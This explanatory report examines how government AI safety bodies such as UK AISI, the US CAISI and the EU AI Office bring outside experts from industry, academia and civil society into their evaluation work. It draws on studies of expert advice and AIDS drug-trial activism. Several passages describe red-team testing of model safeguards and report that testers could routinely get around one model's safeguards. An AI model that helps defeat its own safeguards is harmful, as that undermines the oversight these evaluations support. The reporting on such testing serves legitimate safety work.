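# How government AI safety bodies involve civil society, academia and industry in their technical work

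## Government AI safety bodies and why they invite outsiders

An AI safety body is a government institute or office that evaluates advanced artificial intelligence or develops methods for doing so. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts ten other countries that have followed, including France and Japan. The national bodies cooperate through a group now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network).

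An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. Suppose testers want to know whether a model could help someone break into a company's computers. They put the model in a sealed-off copy of such a system, give it the tools a human intruder would use, set it tasks of rising difficulty and count how many it finishes. To test the safeguards, they play the attacker themselves and try to talk the model into giving help that its developer has trained it to refuse. (A developer is a company that builds advanced AI models, and so has a stake in how governments test and regulate them.)

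Governments have trouble doing technical work on AI safety alone. Companies own the models, and universities have much of the expertise in measurement. The first people to notice that a system is causing harm are often those it harms. AI safety bodies therefore bring in outside experts from companies, universities and civil society organisations, who contribute without joining the staff. How much a body needs them depends a good deal on its legal powers.

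### Testing without the power to compel

Unlike regulators, most AI safety bodies cannot make binding demands or punish refusal. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes the British, American and Japanese institutes as technical government institutions with a clear mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. The institutes' staff do research, help to develop standards and connect governments, industry and society. If they find a dangerous flaw, they can only report it to the developer and to ministers.

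The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). It began as a taskforce in April 2023, became the AI Safety Institute that November and took its present name in February 2025. DSIT wrote in its annual report for 2025 to 2026 that the institute had more than 100 technical staff, had tested over 30 of the most advanced models and had secured access agreements with the major developers. In October, HM Treasury added £120 million to its funding (*Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out, so it relies on the goodwill of the developers.

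Its American counterpart has changed its name twice. The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in the department's statement on the change, "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." In September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The office is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though most writing about it uses the older abbreviation, CAISI.

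CAISSI is a research unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement laboratory. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the unit's official duties, which include making voluntary agreements with developers, running unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical weapons risks, and helping industry write voluntary standards. The unit is also meant to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and to serve as "industry's primary point of contact" in Washington. The same few people therefore examine developers' products and handle developers' relations with the government.

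CAISI has few staff and a small budget. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, AISI, according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* counted about $15 million for 2026 by including part of a government loan, and estimated that AISI had almost six times the money and more than three times the staff. That would give CAISI a few dozen people. NIST's *Careers at CAISI* listed six teams at the end of September 2026, none of which was hiring.

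The office has also lost two directors in the past year, one within days of his appointment in April and the next after a few months. The head of NIST is now filling in. In June the administration stopped the office from publishing its assessments of models. In October the White House was planning to bring in three of the office's senior officials, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by the news site The Information. Critics told the Associated Press they feared that officials might alter or tone down findings in deference to the technology industry. Others thought that moving closer to the president might bring the office more prominence and money.

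The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, differs in that it is a regulator as well as an evaluator. It enforces the EU's AI Act against companies that provide general-purpose AI models (models that can perform many different tasks). Since 2 August 2026, it can request information and documents, obtain access to models, require a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

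The AI Office may not have enough staff to use these powers. Of its 140 staff, 40 work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI put the number working on enforcement at about 35 in Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The organisation Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, called the projected staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

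These differences affect why each body invites outsiders and what those outsiders can influence. AISI and CAISSI have to stay on good terms with developers to keep access to their models. The AI Office can demand the models, but its 35 or 40 people can examine only a limited amount and need outside knowledge to know what to look for. Developers that advise the AI Office may also influence rules they will have to obey, whereas at AISI they may influence a test.

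### What the outsiders know and what they want

Developers have information that stays inside the company: what went into the training data, what internal tests found, how customers use the product, which safeguards failed and what the next model can already do. From government they want early warning of flaws, information about threats that only intelligence services have, tests that are predictable and cheap to comply with, and a say in any rules that follow. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISSI more money and support. Developers have little to fear from a better-funded CAISSI because, as Transformer observed, nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to it.

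Academics bring methods to government AI safety bodies. CAISSI's Applied Systems team, for example, checks benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) for construct validity, or whether a test measures the thing it is named after. The concept comes from decades of university work on psychological and educational testing. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (August 2026) profiled a Professor Abate and directly linked the professor's research on the verification and control of AI systems to the AI Office's mandate. In return, academics want money, data, access to models and something they can publish. Publication can cause conflict with a government office that handles security-sensitive results, and with developers who regard the details as trade secrets.

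Civil society means non-profit organisations that are neither government nor business, such as rights groups, consumer groups and policy institutes. They bring particular knowledge of people affected by AI systems they did not choose to deal with, such as those applying for a benefit or walking past a police camera. Their aims differ. When the Network first met in November 2024, with technical experts from the member governments attending, the Washington policy institute New America called for a wider conversation. New America's *To Ensure a Responsible AI Future, We Need Global Cooperation* (2024) used the Pugwash conferences as a loose model. Those conferences brought together scientists from rival countries from 1957 to discuss nuclear risks. SaferAI wanted firmer action, and with other groups it signed a letter in 2026 urging the AI Office, in Touzet's summary, to "use the powers, actively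 and early".

Everyone on this list has something to gain, which can create a conflict of interest. A conflict of interest is a tie, usually financial, that could bias an expert's judgement on the matter being decided. The Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, defined the term in 2009 as a set of circumstances that creates a risk of undue influence. An expert can therefore have a conflict and still give honest advice, and identifying one is not an accusation. Organisations other than companies can have conflicts too. Transformer's article on CAISI used an idea from a director of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving and disclosed that Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder. Such disclosure lets readers take the tie into account but doesn't remove it.

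### Do the reasons for inviting them hold up?

The case for inviting developers is that they have models, and data about those models, that the government lacks. The argument assumes that the government cannot get these any other way, which is close to true for unreleased models in Britain and America. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced pre-release testing of models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, all of which depends on the companies' consent. Voluntary access does produce results. According to Transformer, OpenAI's safety documents for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found.

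Government testers don't always depend on a developer's goodwill for access to its model. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, so anyone can download and run it. CAISI assessed one such model in 2026, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai. In the EU, the law now provides for access that depends on goodwill elsewhere. Where testers do need a company's cooperation, that is a reason to sign an access agreement with the company, but not to let it help decide which tests to run or what counts as a pass. Developers do know useful things about testing, such as that a clumsily prompted model looks weaker than it is, but testers can listen to their advice without giving them a say in those decisions.

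Universities are supposed to supply methods and criticism, which assumes that academics are able to do the work and free to say what they find. Both assumptions are shaky. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (2023) that about 70 per cent of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2020, up from 21 per cent in 2004, and that industry's models in 2021 were on average 29 times as large as academic ones. A researcher who wants to study the largest systems usually has to borrow one or the computing power to run it. Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla also found, in *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), that more than half of the computer science faculty whose funding they could trace at four leading North American universities had taken money from large technology companies.

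None of this shows that the academics concerned soften their criticism, and some of the sharpest critics of AI companies have worked for them. But a panel of eight professors and two company engineers may be much less weighted towards universities than it looks, and an AI safety body has to ask about grants and computing credits to find out. Company support raises the same question about governments. HM Treasury says OpenAI and Anthropic will support a new British AI biosecurity laboratory, separate from AISI, with up to £200 million in model credits.

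The usual argument for inviting civil society groups is that they see harms that laboratories miss. In 2018, for example, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Amazon's face recognition software, Rekognition, to compare photographs of every member of the US Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs. The software wrongly matched 28 members to people who had been arrested. People of colour made up about a fifth of Congress but nearly two fifths of the false matches. The test cost $12.33. Amazon replied that the ACLU had used the default confidence setting of 80 per cent, and that police should use a much higher one. This was a fair technical point, but it left open how many police forces change the default.

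NIST measured the size of the problem in 2019, when it tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers and found that many of them produced false matches 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. The rights group had noticed a real problem but could not measure it well. The premise therefore holds up for noticing harms, but much less well for building the tests. Few such groups employ people who can design an evaluation, and a group without them may have nothing to say in a technical meeting, or may repeat what a friendlier expert told it. An AI safety body that wants these groups' knowledge would have to pay for technical help for them or ask them for something other than technical comments.

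The remaining argument for inviting outsiders is that people will trust results more when many kinds of people helped produce them. Governments like to stress how varied the participants are. When NIST announced a consortium for its AI safety institute in February 2024, it said there were more than 200 members, including AI creators and users, academics, government and industry researchers, and civil society. NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, said it was bringing these groups together to tackle the problem of measuring the new technology's capabilities, limitations and impacts.

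A membership list doesn't show whether any of the members influenced the work. Sherry Arnstein made this point in 1969 in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, which ranks forms of public involvement by how much power they give the public and classes consultation without influence as tokenism. The US National Research Council reviewed the evidence on public participation in environmental decisions in 2008 and concluded that it can improve both the quality of decisions and their legitimacy, but that badly run participation can make matters worse. When outsiders only attend, a body gains credibility from their reputations, and they share the blame if the results later turn out to be slanted, even though they never saw the work. Whether their involvement justifies trust depends on whether they saw the evidence, whether anyone had to answer their objections, and whether they could dissent in public.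 But the body has to publish its assessments first, or outsiders have nothing to vouch for. CAISI stopped publishing its assessments in June 2026.

### Where the facts stop

All of this would matter less if technical work were purely technical. An AI safety body could then hire the most competent people, whoever paid them, and check their sums. Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, explained why it doesn't work like that in *The Fifth Branch* (1990), her study of the scientists who advise American regulators. (Americans sometimes call the regulatory agencies a fourth branch of government, hence the title.)

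Jasanoff studied committees that advised the Environmental Protection Agency and the Food and Drug Administration on pesticides, air pollution, drugs and suspected causes of cancer. Officially, the scientists supplied facts and the officials made policy, but in practice the questions the scientists received mixed the two. In one of her cases, rats that breathed a lot of formaldehyde developed tumours in the nose. No experiment could directly settle whether people who breathe much less of it are in danger, so somebody had to choose how to extrapolate from rats to humans and from high doses to low ones. A more cautious method gives a higher estimate of the risk, and the choice of method depends partly on biology and partly on whether one would rather overestimate the risk or underestimate it.

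Jasanoff concluded that advisers and officials negotiate the boundary between science and policy case by case, and that advice tends to be accepted when they do this well. She did not think a stricter separation would help, since the boundary cannot be drawn in advance, or that putting the science to a vote would. The best one can hope for, she argued, is "serviceable truth": knowledge that meets scientific standards well enough to support a decision, without sacrificing the people at risk to a demand for impossible certainty.

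AI evaluation fits this description closely. If a model finishes 30 of 100 break-in tasks, that result depends on someone's decisions about how many attempts the model gets, how much computing it may use and how long a human expert spends coaxing it. Someone must also decide whether 30 is alarming. A developer with a launch date and a hospital that has just lost its records to hackers will lean different ways on each of these choices, without either saying anything false. The scope of the testing is also a choice, made before any test begins. CAISSI's mandate is to focus on "demonstrable risks", which sounds scientifically rigorous but also means that risks nobody can yet demonstrate will get less attention. If Jasanoff is right, choosing the members of a technical panel is partly a policy decision, so competence can't be the only criterion.

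### Who knows enough to contribute

A panel that includes outsiders need not include everybody. Harry Collins and Robert Evans, sociologists at Cardiff University, discussed whom to include in *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002). Their colleagues had shown that scientists often dismiss outsiders who turn out to be right. Collins and Evans accepted this but asked which outsiders should be included, since simply calling for more of them gives no way to tell the knowledgeable from the merely concerned.

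They proposed sorting people by what they can do rather than by the certificates they hold. Someone with contributory expertise can do the work of a field and add to it. Someone with interactional expertise can't do the work but can discuss it fluently with those who do, and can follow and question their arguments. Collins, a sociologist, had spent decades among physicists who study gravitational waves. He later tested himself by answering a set of technical questions in writing, as did a physicist, and most of the physicists who read the answers could not tell which were the sociologist's.

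Formal qualifications are a poor guide to either kind of expertise. Collins and Evans drew on Brian Wynne's research into the sheep farmers of Cumbria, in north-west England, after fallout from the Chernobyl reactor landed on their hills in 1986. Government scientists predicted that the contamination would fade within weeks, based on how caesium behaves in clay soils. But the hills were acid peat, where caesium stayed available to plants and sheep for years. When the scientists fenced some sheep into small plots for an experiment, the farmers told them that hill sheep in pens would lose condition and spoil the results. The scientists eventually gave the experiment up. Collins and Evans refused to call the farmers' knowledge "lay expertise", because the farmers were experts in sheep and in those hills, even without formal qualifications.

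On Collins and Evans's view, a benefits caseworker who knows how claimants misread a form can help test an AI system that handles claims, and so can a policy analyst who has learned enough to question an engineer closely. Someone who represents a million consumers but has no particular knowledge of how the system fails is entitled to be heard on the policy, but not to a vote on the test design.

In replies published in 2003, Wynne and Jasanoff both objected that Collins and Evans assumed the technical question had already been posed, when much of the dispute is over who gets to pose it. The public takes part not only to supply missing knowledge but also to hold experts to account and to ask why they are studying one risk and not another. The objection seems right, and it applies strongly to AI evaluation, where choosing the tests is a large part of the work. But the Collins and Evans scheme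 still applies once a body has decided what to test for, because expertise is the right qualification for improving the test. An AI safety body could reasonably invite one group to help decide what to examine and another to help work out how.

### The AIDS activists who changed drug trials

People without credentials have moved from the first kind of guest list to the second. The best-documented case is American AIDS activism, which the sociologist Steven Epstein describes in *Impure Science* (1996).

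In the mid-1980s AIDS was nearly always fatal, and no approved drug worked against the virus. A trial of the first promising drug, AZT, began in 1986 with 282 patients. Some got AZT and others a placebo, and neither they nor their doctors were supposed to know which. The researchers stopped the trial early, after 19 patients on placebo and one on AZT had died. The trial was scientifically very rigorous, but to many people with AIDS, its design seemed to need some of them to die to produce a result. Later trials often also barred participants from taking other medicines, including ones that prevented deadly infections.

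Desperate patients got around the trial rules. Some had their capsules analysed to find out whether they were on placebo. Some shared pills with other participants so that everyone got at least part of a dose. Others lied about their medical history to get in, or took forbidden drugs during the trial. All of this damaged the data, usually without the researchers' knowledge.

Activists in the New York group ACT UP and elsewhere turned this into an argument about method, saying that trials patients could not bear to follow would produce wrong results, however rigorous they looked on paper. To argue this, they had to learn the science. Iris Long, a chemist who joined ACT UP, taught its members how drug research worked. Mark Harrington, a writer with no scientific training, listed the words he didn't understand, and the list grew into a glossary of some 50 pages for the others. They read trial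 protocols and criticised them line by line. They also found allies in a years-long debate among statisticians, siding with those who wanted trials to study the varied mix of patients doctors actually treat rather than groups of similar patients.

The activists had considerable success. Community doctors and patients ran their own trials of inhaled pentamidine, a drug against the pneumonia that killed many people with AIDS, and in 1989 the Food and Drug Administration approved it based on that research. In 1990 a group of prominent statisticians argued in the *New England Journal of Medicine* for broader entry rules and for letting participants take other medicines, much as the activists had. Activists also gained seats on the committees of the government's AIDS trials network, despite some researchers' initial objections. In Collins and Evans's terms, the activists started with knowledge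 the researchers lacked about how patients behave in trials, then became fluent enough in the science to make the researchers listen.

Epstein described the activists' success as mixed. Those who mastered the science were mostly white, male and well educated, and they grew distant from the people they spoke for. In New York some members wanted to stop meeting government officials altogether, and in 1992 many of the treatment specialists left to form their own group. Some who had fought for faster approval came to worry that drugs were reaching patients before anyone knew whether they worked. This worry probably came partly from absorbing the scientists' outlook and partly from learning something true about drugs.

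The activists' strength came only partly from their knowledge. A drug trial needs patients, and the activists could influence whether patients enrolled and followed the rules. Researchers who ignored them risked having no participants or getting worthless results. Civil society groups have no such power over an AI evaluation, because a laboratory can test a model from start to finish without their cooperation. The developer has the scarce resource, which is the model.

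## Admitting outsiders to part of a government meeting

Most outsiders who deal with AI safety bodies are invited to part of a meeting, with an agenda that governments have already set. This is less than the committee seats the AIDS activists won. The Network has worked this way since its first meeting, in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024.

### San Francisco, November 2024

The US Departments of Commerce and State hosted the meeting for the Network's ten founding members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each member was to send technical experts from its AI safety institute or the nearest equivalent. Two months earlier, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Raimondo and U.S. Secretary of State Blinken Announce* (2024) said the hosts would also invite experts from civil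 society, academia and industry to "join portions of the event". These guests were to inform the Network's work and give its members a fuller view of recent developments in AI, but the announcement gave them no part in any decision.

The European Commission's *Fostering global AI safety* (2024) described a meeting with three tracks, covering the risks of synthetic content (such as faked images and voices), the testing of foundation models (large models on which other products are built) and risk assessments for the most advanced systems.

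By the time the guests arrived, the members had finished a good deal of the work. NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*, the fact sheet for the opening day, lists what they had ready:

- a mission statement with four priorities: research, testing, shared guidance on matters such as interpreting test results, and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development;
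- a research agenda on synthetic content, with more than $11 million to pay for work on it;
- results from a first joint test, in which American, British and Singaporean experts examined Meta's Llama 3.1 405B for general knowledge, for its tendency to make things up and for its abilities in several languages;
- a statement that risk assessments should have six properties, among them being transparent, reproducible and "multistakeholder".

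The United States also announced a taskforce on testing AI for national security, made up entirely of government departments and agencies.

Outsiders supplied some of the money. The Knight Foundation pledged $3 million, the Omidyar Network pledged $250,000, and the AI Safety Fund, which leading developers and philanthropies jointly support, pledged $1 million. Together they pledged $4.25 million, nearly two fifths of the total, though the total seems to include only the first year of a four-year Korean commitment. These pledges are the most exact record of what outsiders contributed to the meeting.

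Some academics and civil society groups had a chance to speak before the agenda became public. On 13 September the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton brought people from 15 organisations together with staff of the US AI Safety Institute. The organisations included the National Fair Housing Alliance, the Mozilla Foundation and the Equiano Institute in South Africa. The Institute for Advanced Study's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Listening Session with Academic and Civil Society Leaders* (2024) reports that they wanted the Network to explain its aims, social scientists to help design evaluations, and governments to look at harms from AI already in use, such as bias. They also wanted to know how developers had used test results when building the next version of a model.

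Some of this matches what happened in November. The Network published a mission statement, and one of its three topics was synthetic content, which the participants had worried about. But the topics did not include bias in systems already in use, and outsiders couldn't learn from the announcements what a developer had done about a bad test result. Nobody can say how much the session influenced either outcome, because the summary came from the host and includes no reply from the US institute.

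### Who was in the room

Hundreds of people from government, industry and academia attended the meeting, according to GovTech's *Nations Discuss AI, Ahead of New Presidential Administration*, which reprinted a *San Francisco Chronicle* report. The speakers included Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, EU AI Office director Lucilla Sioli, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California judge who headed the Carnegie Endowment, a policy institute. Stone (2024) reported in *Seth to attend Inaugural Network of AI Safety Institutes Meeting* that the philosopher Seth Lazar was invited.

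According to NIST's fact sheet, civil society leaders and scientists from governments outside the Network would also attend, but the fact sheet has no list of attendees. Neither it nor the press reports by GovTech, TIME and the Associated Press name any rights or consumer groups that came.

The fact sheet doesn't separate open sessions from closed ones either, so readers have to infer the difference from its wording. Journalists heard the speeches and at least one panel on the first day. The members planned to ask "gathered experts" how to put their approach to risk assessment into practice, so outsiders probably joined some of that discussion. In the fact sheet, the Network's governance, structure and timetable were matters for "Network members", which suggests a closed session. None of these accounts describes what the guests said in the working sessions or what the members did with it.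 The EU's diplomatic service advertised a side event, *Brussels to the Bay* (2024), where institute leaders would pass on the main conclusions to people without an invitation.

The best-reported contribution from a guest was an opinion about what the law should be rather than a technical point. Asked about compulsory testing, Amodei said, "We absolutely have to make testing mandatory," and added that governments must be very careful about how they do it. His view was useful to hear, and he was arguing for more regulation of his own company, which the law would bind. But the hosts had invited outsiders for their knowledge of the field, and developers won't necessarily limit their comments to that.

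### From Vancouver to Seoul

In July 2025 the directors of the institutes met in Vancouver, alongside a large machine learning conference. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2025) listed representatives of nine members, all but Kenya, and mentioned no outside guests. But it credited four outside organisations with technical contributions to Australia's part in the Network's joint test of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). They were Data61, part of the national science agency; the non-profit Gradient Institute; the security company Mileva; and an institute at the University of New South Wales. The test examined whether agents leaked sensitive information or assisted fraud, and how they handled cybersecurity tasks.

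The members met again in San Diego in December 2025, alongside another machine learning conference. They dropped "safety" from the Network's name and made the United Kingdom its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* described the meeting as a chance for exchanges between government, academia and industry. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from February 2026, also mentioned researchers and industry, but neither account of the meeting mentioned civil society.

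According to UK AISI, talks between members and the AI industry raised five open questions about evaluation. One was whether testers should use a risk model, meaning a theory of how the thing they measure could lead to real-world harm. "Attendees" pointed out that evaluations don't always measure risk. That is true, and a government scientist could easily have said it, but so could a developer hoping to keep talk of harm out of the test reports. UK AISI doesn't identify the speaker, so readers can't take the speaker's interests into account.

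Civil society returned in July 2026, when the Network met in Seoul. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reported that the Network gathered "alongside industry leaders and civil society organisations" but named none of them. It attributed the discussion of tools, open questions and future guidance to "Network members". Perhaps the guests took a full part and the attribution was carelessly worded.

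The organisers of another Seoul event that month were more open about their partners. The *Seoul Forum on AI Safety & Security* (South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT, 2026) was a two-day event that the Korean institute helped to organise and that people could apply to attend. Its announcement named Microsoft, Google, the benchmarking group MLCommons and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. UK AISI's account of the Network meeting doesn't mention the forum.

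### What the Seoul guidance owes to outsiders

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), at the time of the Seoul meeting. It is for third-party evaluators (organisations that test models they didn't build) and covers tests that a computer grades, often with another language model as the judge. The introduction describes it as "developed from the work of Network members". The document has no acknowledgements, list of contributors or summary of comments received.

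The guidance cites outsiders only for their published work. It refers readers to a protocol from the non-profit METR for testing agents and to advice from the research organisation RAND on measuring how much a model helps a human user. Its bibliography lists many academics, as well as papers led by Hanna Wallach of Microsoft and Laura Weidinger of Google DeepMind, but doesn't name their employers. Readers can therefore trace ideas that came from papers, but not those that came from conversations in San Diego.

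The open questions from San Diego are easier to trace. Industry helped raise them, and governments chose which to answer. By July, three members had each published an answer to one: Singapore on testing whole systems as well as the models inside them, Canada on what evaluators should disclose, and France on what to test first when money is short. The question closest to civil society's concerns, on risk models, is still unanswered, and UK AISI's list has no post on it. The guidance mentions threat models only briefly, as one kind of evidence for choosing a benchmark, and excludes the interpretation of results from its scope.

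In Seoul, as in San Francisco, the outsiders arrived after the main text was complete. They may have more effect on the next text, which will deal with AI agents.

### Why close the door?

The hosts in San Francisco explained why they admitted outsiders to part of the meeting, but not why they closed the rest. The usual reasons for closing a session are trade secrets, national security and the need for officials to disagree in private.

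Trade secrets are a good reason to close a meeting about an unreleased model. Details of how a company built it could help competitors, and officials may be breaking the law if they share them. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from a Washington think tank with funding from Microsoft, warned that institutes might face legal limits on sharing sensitive information about models even with each other. Such secrets are therefore unlikely to come up at the Network's meetings, and its members ran their first joint test on a model that anyone could download.

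National security is a stronger reason to close a meeting. A test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon involves questions and answers that nobody should publish. Canada's post on disclosure argued for openness about an evaluation's purpose and methods, while withholding dangerous test data and techniques for defeating a model's safeguards. This would justify closing a session on particular test results, but hardly one on which subjects the Network should study or how often it should meet.

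Letting members disagree in private is probably the best reason for closing the Network's sessions. In 2024, CSIS described the Network as having no agreed voting rules, so it worked by consensus or by letting members opt in. Ten governments that need to agree have to be able to try out a position and drop it without seeing it reported the next day. In November 2024, the American officials also didn't know what their next president would want.

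This kind of privacy protects speakers but need not hide what they say. The Princeton session ran under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. The host still published the names of the organisations, their requests and the points on which only some of them agreed. As a result, the public knows more about what outsiders told the US institute in this one session in September than about what they told ten governments over two days in November.

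### The developers' private channel

Developers need the Network's meetings less because they deal with the important governments individually. The US institute announced its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. Under the public terms, the institute would get access to major new models before and after release, do joint research on evaluation with the companies, and give them feedback on safety. According to CSIS, Elizabeth Kelly, then the institute's director, said that all the leading developers had committed to working with it on tests. The institute later reached agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

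UK AISI was also testing models before release by 2024, and had begun joint testing with the Americans. In 2025, the British government signed public memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI that were not legally binding. Google DeepMind agreed in December 2025 to share proprietary models, data and ideas with UK AISI for joint research. Under such arrangements, British testers were still finding flaws in new OpenAI and Anthropic models in 2026. The announcements are vague about details such as how long the testers get with each model and whether the company can object to what they publish.

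The difference in access was plain in the week of the San Francisco meeting. The day before it opened, the American and British institutes released findings from their joint pre-release test of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They had tested its abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and found that users could "routinely" get around its safeguards, TIME reported. Anthropic's chief executive also appeared on stage at the meeting.

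Shortly before the San Francisco meeting, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) advised against opening such testing to all ten members of the Network for the time being. Doing so would let more institutes test models before release and give companies one set of procedures instead of several. But more people would hold the secrets, some of them in countries with weaker computer security. A company would also be showing its unreleased model to the EU AI Office, which can now fine it. And companies probably cooperate with the US and UK governments partly because those governments could make life difficult for them, which the Network can't do.

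These are sensible reasons for keeping model access bilateral. They also mean that the most important dealings between developers and AI safety bodies take place where other outsiders can't follow them. (Companies have further channels, including NIST's consortium in the United States and separate workshops for developers in the EU.)

### A seat without a vote

Adan and colleagues wanted to replace ad hoc invitations with membership in three tiers. Under their plan, outsiders would have a known status, and the governments with the most developed institutes would keep control.

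| Tier | Who would belong | Part in decisions | Working groups and resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | Countries with an established AI safety institute or equivalent | Full vote | Lead working groups and use all shared resources |
| Associate | Countries whose government work on AI safety is just beginning | Some access to discussions, no vote | Join working groups and use some resources |
| Observer | Other countries, international organisations, universities, companies and civil society groups | None | Join particular groups or projects and use some resources |

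Under Adan and colleagues' proposal, companies would face extra limits because some critics already thought the institutes were too close to industry. The Network would invite developers to groups that needed their technical knowledge and had a lower risk of industry capture. A group setting the Network's priorities "should not necessarily include companies". The members could also let companies into only some meetings, or take their views mainly through formal consultation. To qualify, a company might have to honour the voluntary safety commitments that developers made at the White House and at the Seoul summit of May 2024. Adan and colleagues also suggested trying out new observers in temporary groups with a single project, so that an arrangement that went badly would end when the project did.

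Much of this would improve on what the Network does now. Formal consultation, in particular, leaves a written record of what a company asked for, which a conversation at a conference doesn't. But the plan relies on being able to tell questions of method from questions of priorities.

### Can companies advise on methods alone?

Adan and colleagues considered a taxonomy of safety-relevant capabilities a suitable subject for company experts, but such a taxonomy can also set the Network's priorities. Suppose the engineers who draft it list only the dangerous capabilities that existing tests can measure. They would include hacking, because a program can check whether a break-in worked, but leave out the ability to manipulate lonely users, because nobody has a good automatic test for it. If institutes then built their test programmes around the list, the Network would prioritise hacking over manipulation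 without anyone in the group having discussed that choice.

The Network acknowledges the problem in its own guidance. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* warns that automatic grading can push evaluators towards measuring what a machine can score easily instead of what they wanted to know. It also advises them to settle the purpose of an evaluation first, since the purpose affects every later choice. The first joint test showed that even small differences in method can change the results.

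Still, some questions really are about method, and if an answer is wrong, someone else can find the mistake. The guidance recommends, as a rule of thumb, that evaluators use 70 to 80 per cent of their test questions to find the best way of prompting a model, and keep the rest unseen for the final score. Otherwise they might tune their prompts to the questions they report on. A company engineer can argue for a different split, and a statistician can check the argument. Others can also check advice on whether a hosting service is running a degraded copy of a model.

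People may give different answers about the taxonomy because they disagree about what matters, and no check can show that one of them is wrong. So the plan could work if the members sorted the questions one by one, instead of assuming that everything on a methods group's agenda is technical, and were willing to move a question out of the group when it involved more than method. Adan and colleagues made a start by proposing that the Network not take up how much risk is acceptable, because that depends more on values than on evidence.

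### What civil society would gain

Observer status would formally give a civil society group the same rights as a company. Either could join some working groups and receive some shared material, but could not vote. Adan and colleagues barely discussed civil society groups. They mentioned them as possible observers in the text but left them out of their summary table, which lists universities and companies.

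Even with equal rights in the meeting, a developer would have more chances to influence officials than a housing charity would. If it disliked a working group's conclusions, it could raise them again the following week with the American or British officials testing its model. The Network's habit of meeting alongside machine learning conferences adds to the imbalance, because company researchers and many academics already attend them, while a charity would have to pay for travel and find a reason to go. The participants in Princeton suggested that governments offer civil society incentives to respond, which could include paying for its time.

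One advantage of the proposal is that its special restrictions apply to companies, so the members could admit civil society groups to the discussion of priorities and keep developers out. This would suit groups that are best at noticing harms others have missed, and they wouldn't need to know how to split a set of test questions. The members would still have to ask who funds each group, because some depend on donors with strong views about which AI risks matter most.

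Adan and colleagues didn't go that far, and the Network's later announcements mention no tiers. Outsiders still attend as guests when members invite them.

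## Joining a government consortium under a research agreement

In the United States, organisations can apply to join a NIST consortium that helps work out how to measure AI, whereas the Network's guests need an invitation. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), the founding notice, opened it to companies, universities, non-profits and other government agencies. The group became the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium in May 2026. Members sign a research contract and work in task groups, and some of what they write is supposed to end up in technical standards.

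### Applying

An applicant sends NIST a letter of interest describing the role it wants to play, its expertise, and the products, data or other technical means it would bring. NIST estimates on its application page that this takes about five minutes. The letter should contain no trade secrets, because NIST won't keep it confidential. The applicant doesn't have to explain who funds it or what it hopes to gain.

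NIST then screens applicants under "internal processes and procedures", which its *AI Consortium FAQs* do not explain. It chooses among applicants with complete letters on a first-come, first-served basis and invites those it selects to sign the contract.

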